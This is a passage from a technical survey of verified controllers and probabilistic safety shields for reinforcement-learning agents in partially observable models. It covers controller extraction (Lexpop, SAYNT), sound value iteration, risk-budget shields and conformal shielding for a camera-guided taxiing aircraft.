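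In their example, three states look alike, the agent can go up or down, and it has to reach a goal with probability at least 0.9. The first controller has one node and always goes up. The model checker finds that this controller reaches the goal with probability 1/3 and marks two of the three states as critical. The choice there is definite, so the entropy is 0. Because this is below the threshold of 0.5, the method adds a node. The new controller meets the requirement by going up in node 0 and switching to node 1, then going down and switching back.

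The entropy test is a rule of thumb and can be wrong. If the first controller had gone up half the time, the entropy would have been 1 and the method would have retrained the network, even though the task needs memory. Random choices can also be correct, as in the cheese maze, where the memoryless policy that wins from the top corners moves east or west at random in two of the cells.

The paper's abstract describes the results as "within 2% of optimal benchmark values". The comparison with conventional solvers only partly supports this. The two solvers tested, PRISM-POMDP and SolvePOMDP, finished on seven of the 13 problems, and the table gives the better of their results. The values for Maze and Grid are expected costs, so lower is better, while those for Navigation are probabilities of success.

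| Problem | States | Extracted controller | Best solver | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze(1) | 11 | 4.33 | 4.30 | 0.7% |
| Maze(2) | 14 | 5.34 | 5.23 | 2.1% |
| Maze(5) | 23 | 13.29 | 12.04 | 10.4% |
| Grid(3) | 9 | 2.90 | 2.88 | 0.7% |
| Grid(4) | 16 | 4.20 | 4.13 | 1.7% |
| Grid(5) | 25 | 5.91 | 5.42 | 9.0% |
| Navigation(4) | 256 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.1% |

On Maze(5), the controller is about 2% worse than PRISM-POMDP's result of 13.00, but SolvePOMDP found a clearly better policy. In both Maze and Grid, the controller falls furthest short on the largest problem that a solver could finish. On the other six problems, the solvers ran out of memory or did not support the task, so nobody knows how far the controllers are from optimal.

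The method scales to larger problems. The largest, Navigation(20), has 160,000 states, and the method took a little over two hours to find a controller that succeeds with probability 0.98. Learned memory also did far better than hand-made memory on large problems. On Grid(25), the controller from the 2019 method had 24 nodes and an expected cost of 531, while the extracted one had 16 nodes and an expected cost of 35.

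### Lexpop

The networks in both papers learned by copying an agent that could see the full state. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copying with reinforcement learning, so the network can learn when to gather information. Its system, Lexpop, trains the network, extracts a controller and passes it to the model checker Storm.

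A small recurrent network is trained with PPO, one of the algorithms used in the shielding experiments. Storm was too slow as a simulator, so the researchers wrote a new one that runs 256 copies of the model in parallel. Training took about 23 minutes per problem on a laptop processor.

This training does not enforce safety. When the task is to reach a target, the network receives 40 points for reaching it and no penalty for failing, because penalties usually made the policies too cautious. Training also discounts rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a target 600 steps away counts for only 5% of its full value. The final check uses the objective stated in the model instead of the training rewards and discount, so these training choices can make the controller worse but can't make its verified value wrong.

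Hudák and colleagues also had trouble with masks, which had helped in the shielding experiments. In their models, some actions are unavailable in some states. When they masked these actions out of the network's choices, learning sometimes broke down, because PPO is designed for actions drawn from the distribution that the network produced. It worked better to let the network choose unavailable actions and have the simulator replace them with random available ones.

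To extract the controller, the researchers recorded the trained network's observations and actions over more than a million steps. They tried two methods on the same data.

The first, Alergia, is an established algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the recorded histories in a tree in which histories with the same beginning share a branch. It then compares what the network did after different histories. If a statistical test finds no difference in behaviour after two histories, the algorithm merges the corresponding points in the tree, since whatever distinguishes the histories apparently did not affect what the network did. The remaining points are the memory nodes. If a finite controller underlies the network's behaviour, Alergia recovers it exactly given enough data.

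The second method, which the researchers call a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network (SIG), is new. It trains another recurrent network to predict the recorded actions, but this network has to pass its memory through a layer with one output for each memory node. After every step the layer should pick a single node, and a hard choice like that gives the training algorithm no gradient to follow. SIG therefore computes a soft choice

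y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

where p contains the scores of the nodes, g contains random numbers from a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and τ is a positive number called the temperature. At a high temperature, y blends several nodes and training runs smoothly. As the temperature falls, y approaches a random choice of one node with the probabilities given by softmax(p). The researchers lower τ during training. Afterwards they feed in each combination of node and observation and write down the resulting probabilities, which fill the two tables of the controller.

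SIG has no theorem like Alergia's, but the user can set the maximum number of nodes. With the rounding bottleneck of Carr, Jansen and Topcu, each added neuron can triple the maximum number of nodes. The size of Alergia's controllers depends on the data, and in the worst case they took six times as long to verify.

### The comparison with SAYNT

Hudák and colleagues compared Lexpop with SAYNT, a solver that works directly from the model. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues built SAYNT from two older methods with opposite weaknesses (*Search and Explore*, 2023).

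The older methods are belief exploration and policy search. Belief exploration works out which beliefs the agent can reach, up to some limit, and assumes the agent follows a simple fallback controller beyond it. It does badly when the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs, which can happen even in a tiny model. Policy search tries controllers with one node, then two, and so on, and uses the model checker to rule out many at once. It does badly when the controller needs several nodes. In one small example with only nine reachable beliefs, there were about 20 billion candidates to search.

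SAYNT passes the best controller from belief exploration to policy search, and vice versa. Belief exploration uses the controller it receives as a better fallback, and policy search uses the one it receives to narrow the candidates. On a test model in which the agent should reach a target in as few steps as possible, belief exploration alone found a policy that takes 18,870 steps on average, and policy search found one that takes 8,223. When belief exploration used the policy search result as its fallback, the average fell to 6,471. After further exchanges, SAYNT reached the optimum of 4,805 steps.

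Hudák and colleagues gave SAYNT 30 minutes for each problem, about as long as Lexpop needed. They ran Lexpop ten times, because its results depend on chance, and averaged the middle half. Higher values are better in every row. The last three rows are probabilities of reaching the target, and negative values are costs.

| Problem | States | SAYNT, verified | Network, estimated | Alergia, verified | SIG, verified |
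|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

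Lexpop clearly outperformed SAYNT on the five largest problems, where SAYNT relied mostly on a memoryless policy that it found at the start and could hardly improve. The difference on maze-10 was not statistically significant. On rocks-16, Lexpop's SIG controllers performed about a third worse than SAYNT's. The neural network performed almost as poorly, so the loss came mostly from training rather than extraction.

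On the other tasks, the extracted controllers performed almost as well as the networks. SIG's controllers had only three memory nodes, which suggests that the networks made little use of their much larger memory on these tasks. The network's values are estimates from simulated runs, so they support statistical claims but not proofs. The simulation also counted runs unfinished after 600 steps as failures. The controllers' values are calculated from the equations for the whole Markov chain, with no time limit.

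Each of the ten controllers has its own verified value, so a designer can keep the best one. Verifying controllers after training, rather than trusting training to go well, means that a bad run wastes time but does not go undetected.

### What a verified 0.58 proves

The drone controller provably reaches its target with probability 0.58 in the model, so it fails in 42% of runs. "Verified" describes how the researchers obtained this probability, not whether it is high enough. A reach-avoid shield guarantees that the agent never enters a bad state, whereas Lexpop may return a controller that often does, along with an accurate probability of success.

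The probability of reaching the target also does not distinguish between ways of failing, such as a drone crashing or circling forever. A designer who cares about the difference can use the model checker to check a second property of the same Markov chain. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) does this for a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. The policy with the best chance of winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy designed for the cherries does so with probability 0.91. Similarly, a controller trained only to reach a target can fall short on a safety requirement that was not part of its training.

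A verified value also doesn't show how much better another controller could do. SAYNT's 0.40 on the drone problem was verified too, and Lexpop achieved a much higher value. The best possible value might be 0.60 or 0.95. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that in general no finite-state controller attains the best value, and controllers can only get closer and closer to it.

An upper limit would help, and the value for an agent that sees the full state provides one that takes little computation. In a version of the board game in which someone secretly steals fruit before the start, Volk and colleagues found this limit to be 0.666, close to 0.660, the best value for players who cannot see the trees. The limit is much less useful in problems where seeing the state makes a large difference.

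### Controllers for a whole family of models

All these values depend on the probabilities in the model, and in the board game the effect is large. With a fair die, the players can win with probability 0.63. If the probability of each face may differ from 1/6 by up to 1/36, Volk and colleagues find that the best achievable chance of winning can be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.80.

One remedy is to verify a controller against many models. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite family of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations but different transition probabilities and rewards. The agent does not know which POMDP it faces. A controller is judged by its value in the worst one, so the guarantee holds for every model in the family but does not extend to models outside it.

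Hudák and colleagues extended Lexpop to such families. They train a network on a few members and extract a controller. A program called PAYNT then searches the family for the member in which this controller does worst. They add that member to the training set and repeat the process, continuing to train the same network. The newest member receives about 60% of the simulated runs, and each older one receives 40% as many as the member added after it, so the network trains mostly on the newest member without entirely forgetting the earlier ones.

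They compared the results with rfPG, an earlier method that also looks for the worst member but improves the controller directly, using the model to compute how each entry in the controller's tables affects the value. Both methods had one hour. The table gives worst-case values, again averaged over the middle half of ten runs.

| Problem | States | Models | rfPG | Lexpop, Alergia | Lexpop, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
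| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 | 294.68 |
| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 | −218.29 |
| network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 | 3.78 |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 | −163.15 |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 | −170.53 |
| moving_obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −158.98 | −86.86 |

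rfPG was better on the two smallest problems and Lexpop on the larger ones. The widest margins, on drone-2-6-1 and moving_obstacles, need some caution. rfPG's computations grow so fast that the researchers had to limit it to a single memory node on these two problems, so Lexpop was competing with memoryless policies. On avoid, the averages favour Lexpop, but the best of rfPG's ten runs was slightly better than the best of Lexpop's.

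Extraction lost more performance here than with single models. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. Some gap is expected, because the researchers tested the network on the members in its training set and the controller on the worst member of the whole family. To explain the rest, they trained an imitation without the layer that forces its memory into separate nodes. It performed as well as the original network, so they attribute the gap to the limit on memory. This seems plausible, since an agent in a family of models has to remember clues about both the hidden state and which model it is in.

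The choice of training models also mattered. When the researchers added random members of the drone family instead of the worst ones, training became unstable and the controllers' worst-case values fell far below the network's results on its training set. A network can perform well on its training models while the controller extracted from it fails badly on another member of the family, and only a search of the whole family reveals this.

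### When the model checker stops too early

The value of a controller is the exact solution of a set of equations, but a model checker usually only approximates it. The standard method, value iteration, starts with a value of 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly replaces each state's value with the average value of its possible next states. After k rounds, each value is the probability of reaching the goal within k steps, so the values rise towards the true ones. The program stops when a round changes the values by less than a threshold, typically 10⁻⁶.

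A small change does not imply a small error. Suppose that at every step a robot reaches its goal with probability 0.00006, crashes with probability 0.00004 and otherwise stays where it is. It eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.00006 / 0.0001 = 0.6. If the current estimate is x, the next round changes it by

0.00006 + 0.9999 · x − x = 0.0001 · (0.6 − x)

Each round therefore removes only one ten-thousandth of the remaining error. After about 41,000 rounds, the change per round falls below 10⁻⁶, so the program stops and reports 0.59, although the error is still 0.01.

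This also happens in real tools. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran Storm and PRISM, another widely used model checker, on a small model with a true value of 0.75. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248. A threshold of 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, still with no indication of the size of the error. In *Optimistic Value Iteration*, Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) state that the threshold has, in general, no formal relation to the final error.

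The error always makes the computed value too low. This is cautious for the probability of reaching the goal, but not for the probability of a crash. For the robot above, the program would report a crash probability of about 0.39 instead of 0.40, so a controller could pass a safety check that it should fail. Expected costs also come out too low.

Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second sequence that starts at 1 and falls. The true value always lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop when they are close enough and return the midpoint. This takes longer, with about 131,000 rounds for the robot example to get an error below 10⁻⁶ and roughly 300,000 for Quatmann and Katoen's small model. The program also has to first find any groups of states that can never reach the goal and set their values to 0, because the states in such a group can otherwise keep each other's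 upper values at 1 forever.

Quatmann and Katoen get by with fewer rounds on many problems by also tracking the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. In a Markov chain, the true value equals the probability of reaching the goal within k steps plus the probability of reaching it later. The later part is the chance of being undecided, multiplied by some average of the values of the undecided states. For each undecided state s, the program computes

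(probability of reaching the goal from s within k steps) / (1 − probability of still being undecided after k steps)

The smallest and largest of these ratios are safe bounds for that average. The robot example has only one undecided state, and its ratio after one round is 0.00006 / 0.0001 = 0.6, so both bounds already equal the true value.

In optimistic value iteration, Hartmanns and Kaminski instead run ordinary value iteration, guess an upper bound slightly above the result, and test the guess with further rounds. If every value falls, the guess is a valid upper bound. For the robot, a guess of 0.601 falls to 0.6009999, which confirms it, while a guess of 0.595 rises to 0.5950005 and fails. After a failed guess, the program continues from below with a smaller threshold and guesses again. Hartmanns and Kaminski report that ordinary value iteration is already accurate enough on most known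 problems, so the first guess often succeeds. In the board game, the two methods gave results within a millionth of each other, and optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds instead of 0.015.

A sound method can still give wrong results if the program that implements it rounds numbers or contains a bug. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) proves the program correct, including its rounding, which always goes in the safe direction. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) instead have an unverified model checker produce certificates that a much simpler program can check.

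Their evidence, called a certificate, lists a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state. The checking program applies the equations to these bounds once, in exact arithmetic. If no upper bound rises, all the upper bounds are valid. The lower bounds are valid if none of them falls and every state with a positive lower bound has a finite distance to the goal. Without the distance condition, two states that lead only to each other could both pass the check with a lower bound of 0.9, even though neither can reach the goal. The researchers proved the checking program correct with a proof assistant. When they ran ordinary interval iteration without special care over rounding, many of the certificates were invalid.

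With safer rounding or exact arithmetic, 396 of 447 test problems were solved and certified. Producing a certificate usually took less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states and usually ran out of time above ten million. The large drone problem has 520,000 states and Lexpop's controller has three memory nodes, so the resulting Markov chain has at most about 1.6 million states. The certificate would not cover the earlier step of expanding the model's written description into its full list of states and transitions, because nobody has verified the program that does this yet.

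## A shield that is both sound and complete, and what it requires

The checks in the previous section give the failure probability of one finished controller. A designer who can accept some risk may want a limit on that probability for every policy a learner tries, during and after training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues construct a shield that enforces such a limit. It allows only safe policies, and in its exact form it allows all of them. Their agent sees the full state but knows only a range for each transition probability.

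This result is consistent with the two-room theorem in the first section, which rules out such a shield for some models. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid a contradiction by making the agent commit in advance to how much risk it will take in each possible next situation.

### Why a limit on total risk is harder than a ban

When the agent sees the full state, a shield can enforce a ban on bad states by checking each action separately, but whether an action keeps total risk within a limit also depends on what the agent did earlier. In an example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three states. The last carries an unavoidable 10% risk of disaster. In each of the first two, the agent chooses between an action without risk and one with a 10% risk. One risky action brings the total to 1 − 0.9² = 19%, and two bring it to 27.1%. With a limit of 20%, the risky action in the second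 state is acceptable only if the agent did not take the one in the first.

Many practical shields ignore the past. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the δ-shield, which allows any action nearly as safe as the safest one available. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if the agent can still keep its future risk within the limit. They leave out past risk to keep the computation tractable. In the three-state example, their rule would allow both risky actions under a 20% limit, since each leaves a future risk of 19%.

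A shield that adds up past risk handles this example, because the run can continue in only one way. When chance can lead the agent to different places, the shield must also account for what the agent would have done in the others. In the two-room model, the agent enters either room with probability ½, and its probability of dying must not exceed ½. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which is complete but not sound. It assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions in the other room, so it allows the fatal action in both rooms, and an agent that takes it in both is certain to die. Their pessimistic shield, which is sound but not complete, assumes the riskiest actions in the other room and so never allows the fatal action in either.

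A designer can do better than the pessimistic shield by dividing the risk beforehand, for example by allowing the fatal action in room 1 and never in room 2. Heck and colleagues call a sound shield saturated if admitting any further policy would make it unsound. Many saturated shields exist for the same model, and each excludes safe policies that another admits.

To approach a saturated shield, the method starts with a ban and goes through a log of the agent's choices. It adds a choice to the shield if the worst policy the enlarged shield allows still meets the limit. The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it grew during an episode, it could permit the fatal action in whichever room the agent had entered, and the agent would die.

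The table shows results for an agent that ignores safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The δ-shield here lets each choice add a fixed amount of risk. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged.

| Problem | States | Risk, no shield | Allowed, ban | Allowed, δ-shield | Risk, δ-shield | Allowed, from log | Risk, from log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 15 | 12.5% | 2% | 74% | 12.5% | 97% | 12.5% |
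| Power management | 797 | 47.9% | 77% | 100% | 47.9% | 91% | 9.7% |
| Drone | 1,859 | 24.0% | 21% | 100% | 24.0% | 66% | 20.0% |
| Large drone | 87,000 | 91.2% | 16% | 92% | 13.9% | 74% | 20.0% |

The δ-shield exceeded the limit on two problems. On the largest problem, it allowed more choices than the shield built from the log and still resulted in less risk, but nobody could have relied on that in advance.

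### Declaring risk in advance

A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) replaces each transition distribution with a set of distributions. For action a in state s, the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution over next states that might be the true one. An imaginary adversary picks a distribution from the set at each step. A policy is safe if the probability of ever entering a bad state is at most p, whatever the adversary picks.

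"Bad states" can also represent rules about sequences of events. In one test problem, an agent that touches a bomb must spend two consecutive steps with a medic soon afterwards. A small automaton tracks whether the agent is still on time, and the shield treats the automaton's current state as part of the overall state.

The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, a program computes a bound β(s) for every state. This is an upper bound on the risk that remains if the agent acts as safely as possible from s onwards and the adversary does its worst. In bad states β(s) = 1. Elsewhere β(s) must be at least minₐ max Σ μ(s′) · β(s′), where the maximum is over the distributions μ in 𝒫(s, a).
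2. The agent starts with a risk budget y = p. At each step it picks a probability π(a) for every action. For every action a and next state s′, it also declares a budget vₐ(s′) between β(s′) and 1.
3. The shield accepts the choice if Σₐ π(a) · max Σ μ(s′) · vₐ(s′) ≤ y, again with the maximum over 𝒫(s, a).
4. The environment moves to some state s′, and vₐ(s′) becomes the agent's new budget.

In the two-room model, the two declared budgets must average at most ½, and the fatal action needs a budget of 1. An agent that plans to take the fatal action in only one room, whichever it is, declares 1 for that room and 0 for the other, and the shield accepts. The shield rejects an agent that plans to take it in both rooms, because the budgets would average 1. The shields that Heck and colleagues study receive no such declaration, only the choices along the path the agent actually takes.

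**Every admitted policy is safe.** The condition in step 3 ensures that the expected budget never rises, whatever the adversary does. In a bad state the budget is 1, because β is 1 there. The probability of having entered a bad state by any given step is therefore at most the expected budget, which is at most p. The agent also never runs out of actions, unlike the robot in the doorway two sections ago, because its budget is always at least β(s), which is enough to allow the safest action.

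**The shield admits every safe policy.** After each history, a safe policy leaves some worst-case risk V of entering a bad state, and the agent can declare exactly these risks as its budgets. At the start, V is at most p because the policy is safe. Later, V always equals the worst-case average of the risks that could follow, so the declared budgets satisfy the condition. They also respect the lower limit β(s′), provided that β is exactly the lowest achievable risk, since no policy can have a lower risk than that.

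In practice β is usually slightly too high, and the shield then excludes some safe policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues bound the damage. If β is wrong by at most d, then for each safe policy the shield admits another that behaves differently in at most a fraction

ε = d / (d + p − β(start))

of runs. With d = 0.001, p = 0.05 and β(start) = 0.01, this is 2.4%. If every run earns a total reward between −B and B, the loss in expected reward is at most 2Bε.

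"Every safe policy" means every policy that is safe for all distributions in the sets. Suppose the agent knows only that the probability of entering room 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it plans no risk in room 2, it can declare at most 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83, for room 1, so it may take the fatal action there with probability at most 5/6. If the true probability of entering room 1 is ½, always taking that action would have been safe, but the agent cannot prove that. The shield is stricter still because the adversary may change its choice from step to step, whereas the probabilities in a real environment may be fixed.

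### Learning the ranges from samples

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues obtain the sets by sampling each action in each state and counting the resulting states. For every transition they compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. If 100 of 1,000 samples led to a certain state, the 95% interval for that transition runs from 0.082 to 0.120.

The guarantee holds only if all the intervals are right at once, so the researchers divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the transitions. In a model with 100,000 transitions, each interval may be wrong with probability only 0.0000005. The interval in the example then widens only to about 0.06 to 0.155. Galesloot and colleagues build their intervals from a fixed set of past runs using Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler bound that would give about 0.01 to 0.19 here.

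A transition that has never been observed may still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues let the designer supply either the list of possible transitions, as in the earlier sections, or a minimum probability for every possible transition. In the second case, the program rules out unseen transitions once the observed ones provably account for nearly all the probability. With a minimum of 0.01 and the confidence level above, this takes about 1,500 samples for an action that always leads to the same state.

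The result is a PAC guarantee. In one test problem, a version of Pacman with one ghost, there is 95% confidence that the true probabilities lie in the sets. If they do, the ghost catches the player with probability at most 5%.

### Safety and reward in the experiments

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions of each of three problems: Pacman, a grid with bombs, and a media player that must keep its buffer from emptying. In most of the six versions, the shields covered about 1,000 to 5,000 states. The researchers used 10 to 20,000 samples for each state and action, and compared their shields with one built from the true probabilities and one that treated the observed frequencies as exact.

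Their shields kept the risk within the limit at every sample size at which the program could build them. With few samples, the shields were restrictive and the agents earned less. As the samples increased, the rewards approached those of the agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In the version of Pacman where the player sometimes slips, the smallest samples gave probability ranges so wide that even the safest policy could not be proven to meet the limit, so no shield existed. Agents with the shield based on observed frequencies often earned high rewards, but they frequently broke the limit at small and medium sample sizes.

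These measurements are a weak test of the 5% limit. Each result comes from 45 evaluation episodes, 15 for each of three training runs. Even if all 45 were safe, they would show only that the risk is below about 6.4%, with 95% confidence. The safety claim therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments mainly show how much reward the agent gives up.

The tested shields were also not complete, unlike the shield in the theorem. Letting the learner choose a budget for every possible next state would have made training harder, so the researchers gave up completeness for convenience, much as Junges and colleagues gave it up for speed. Their program uses a fixed rule that adds the same margin to β(s′) everywhere. In the two-room model, this would give each room a budget of ½. The agent could take the fatal action half the time in each room, but it could not take it always in one and never in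 the other, although that policy is safe.

### Collecting the samples safely

Sampling every action in every state means taking dangerous actions too. On the bomb grid, which has 225 states and five actions, collecting 20,000 samples of each state-action pair requires 22.5 million moves. This is practical in a simulator that can start from any state, but not with a real robot.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that collects the data while the agent learns. The method assumes a known list of transitions and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. A cautious shield blocks actions that the agent has tried too few times to judge, which prevents the agent from gathering more data about them. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield and act at random in 5% of its steps,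 which makes training less safe.

Their shield allows an action if the agent can keep the risk over the next 100 steps below 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is closest to that of the safest action. Like the shield of Galesloot and colleagues, it does not count past risk, so it does not guarantee a limit on total risk. In a simulated aircraft problem, the final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. In a problem where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, they were unsafe in 4% of episodes and earned a reward of 8.27. A shield given the true probabilities had a similar risk, 4.5%, but earned 19.86, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

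The shield's horizon also affected safety. In one problem, the agent chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield did not stop the agent from taking the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. Raising the horizon to 100 steps eliminated unsafe episodes but lowered the reward from 9.57 to 5.12.

### What fails when the state is hidden

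The first obstacle is collecting the data, because counting how often an action leads from s to s′ requires seeing both states. A simulator can reveal them, but an agent with limited sensors cannot produce these counts from its own experience.

The bound β is harder to handle. A program can list one number for every state, but when an agent cannot see the state, its risk depends on its belief, and there are infinitely many beliefs. If the agent knows the probabilities only as ranges, it also cannot compute its belief exactly. Suppose the door sensor from the first section reports "open" for between 70% and 90% of open doors. One such report then raises the belief that the door is open from 0.5 to somewhere between 0.70 and 0.75.

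The budget rule would still work if the probabilities were known. The agent could declare a budget for each possible observation instead of each state, and the expected budget would never rise. But valid bounds for the beliefs are hard to compute, and how hard depends on the limit.

When the limit is zero, every budget must be zero, and only the belief's support (the states with nonzero probability) matters. The support is also all that matters for almost-sure reach-avoid specifications, where a complete shield allows every action that keeps the agent in the maximal winning region. A policy that meets the specification never leaves this region, so the shield never blocks it. A shield can therefore be complete even with hidden states, but this requires exponential computation in the worst case.

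The undecidability results in the first section rule out a shield that is both sound and complete for general probability thresholds. If the agent must reach a goal with probability above, say, 2/3, no program can compute such a shield for every model. A limit on the probability of entering bad states, the kind Hamel-De le Court and colleagues enforce, is somewhat more tractable because an algorithm can approximate the lowest achievable risk. But the algorithm would have to do this for each new belief the agent reaches, which could take very long each time.

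Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider a shield that observes less than the agent. Their Pacman shield tracks the player and the ghost but not the coins, which affect only the reward. It remains sound, but their completeness proof requires that the shield's past observations determine the full state. This holds in Pacman because the player's route determines which coins are left. One version of the media player does not meet this condition, because the shield does not track a buffer that empties at random.

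### Learning a shield from accidents

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a shield that needs no model. Whenever an agent takes a catastrophic action, the program stores the state and the action in a table, and the shield blocks that pair from then on. If the labels are right, the shield blocks only catastrophic actions, so it is complete and allows every safe policy from the beginning. It is not sound, because it cannot prevent the first accident of each kind, whereas the shields that Junges and colleagues compute are sound but incomplete.

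The test used a grid where lava covered some tiles in about 6% of episodes. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and -1,000 for stepping into lava. The agent that combined the table with PPO was the only one to settle on the best policy. Two versions of a risk-averse algorithm had fewer accidents because they hardly moved. All the other algorithms repeated a mistake within the first 200 episodes, but the agent with the table never did. When ten agents shared one table, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

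There can still be many accidents. The grid has about 2 × 10²⁵ possible lava layouts, and the researchers treat lava on each tile as a separate kind of danger, so the agent learns nothing about one tile from an accident on another. The table worked because a few layouts accounted for most of the danger.

The method also requires identifying the action that caused the accident, and that action may have come long before the accident itself. If a car is already certain to crash, blocking its last action is useless, so the table has to contain the earlier action that made the crash unavoidable. Shperberg and colleagues assume that the agent receives this label immediately, and suggest that a simulator or an accident investigation could supply it.

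Finally, the shield must be able to identify the state to look it up. In the lava test, the agent could not see the lava, but it received a signal that identified all but the rarest layouts. Without such a signal, the table could store only observations. At the junction in the first section, an agent that went left after a blue light would crash, and the table would then block left after either colour. After the next red light, the agent would have to go right and crash again, and the table would then block both actions.

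## Steering an aircraft by camera: guarantees when perception is learned

The shield in the previous section is for an agent that sees the true state but knows the transition probabilities only as ranges. By contrast, when an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway by camera, engineers can model how it moves, but a neural network has to estimate its position from images and makes mistakes. Nobody can write down the probability of every image at every position, so engineers have to model these mistakes from tests.

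TaxiNet is a standard test problem. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to that line. Researchers usually divide the distance into five ranges and the angle into three, which gives 15 positions, and add one state for failure. At each step the aircraft goes straight, turns left or turns right. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or rotates too far. Running the network on labelled images produces a table of how often it outputs each position for each true position. In POMDP terms, the network's output is the observation, and the table gives estimates of the observation probabilities O(z | s).

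### When any misreading is possible

The support-based shield that Carr and colleagues used with learning agents needs only a list of the observations possible in each state. When a neural network produces the observations, it is hard to rule any of them out. Even if 300 test images from one position never produce a certain misreading, its true rate could still be almost 1%, so a careful designer has to treat nearly every misreading as possible. But an observation removes a state from the support only if that state could never have produced it, so the observations then eliminate almost no states.

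A large support is a problem when no action is safe in all of its states. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues use a model of the taxiway in which this happens easily. At the far left edge, an aircraft pointing left has to turn right, because going straight would take it off the taxiway and turning left would rotate it too far. If it is pointing right, turning right would rotate it too far. A support that contains both states therefore has no safe action, even if the aircraft is almost certainly pointing left.

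Scarbro and Mangal computed a support-based shield for TaxiNet in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, using misreading rates measured on a real taxiing system. They found no winning support. Every support the aircraft could reach contained states with conflicting requirements, so the shield could not allow any action.

### Prediction sets

The conformal shield of Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues leaves out the unlikely positions. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's single best guess into a set of guesses. The set contains the right answer with a probability that the user chooses, say 95%. For a network with one output, the standard procedure is:

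1. Set aside some labelled images that the network has not trained on. The researchers used 825 of the 5,500 images they collected with a simulated robot in place of the aircraft.
2. For each of these images, record the probability that the network gave to the true position.
3. Sort these probabilities and take the 41st lowest as a cutoff.
4. For a new image, put every position into the prediction set whose probability is at least the cutoff.

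The set misses the true position only if the network gives that position a probability below the cutoff. If the new image is of the same kind as the other 825, the probability given to its true position is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 826. The chance that it is among the lowest 41 is 41/826, just under 5%.

The conformal shield combines these sets with an ordinary shield for an aircraft that sees its true position. For each position s, a model checker computes the set Δ(s) of actions after which some policy can keep the risk of failure over the next few steps at or below a limit λ. When the network returns a prediction set, the conformal shield allows only the actions that are in Δ(s) for every s in the set. A support-based shield applies the same rule to its support, but unlike the support, the prediction set is computed from the current image alone and may leave out the true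 position.

If no action is allowed at every position in the set, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues suggest that the aircraft could take another picture, halt or alert a human operator. These options are reasonable on a taxiway, but they may not be available to an agent that has to act at every moment, such as an aircraft in flight.

The researchers used a model checker to compute how runs of up to 30 steps end. Their sets had a nominal coverage of 95%, 99% or 99.5%. Higher coverage made the sets larger, so fewer runs failed and more got stuck. At 95%, the aircraft got stuck fairly rarely and completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best estimate. At 99% and above, it completed fewer runs than with that shield because it got stuck so often.

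### One step and the whole run

Two different safety statements appear in this work, and neither covers the whole run of a camera-guided aircraft.

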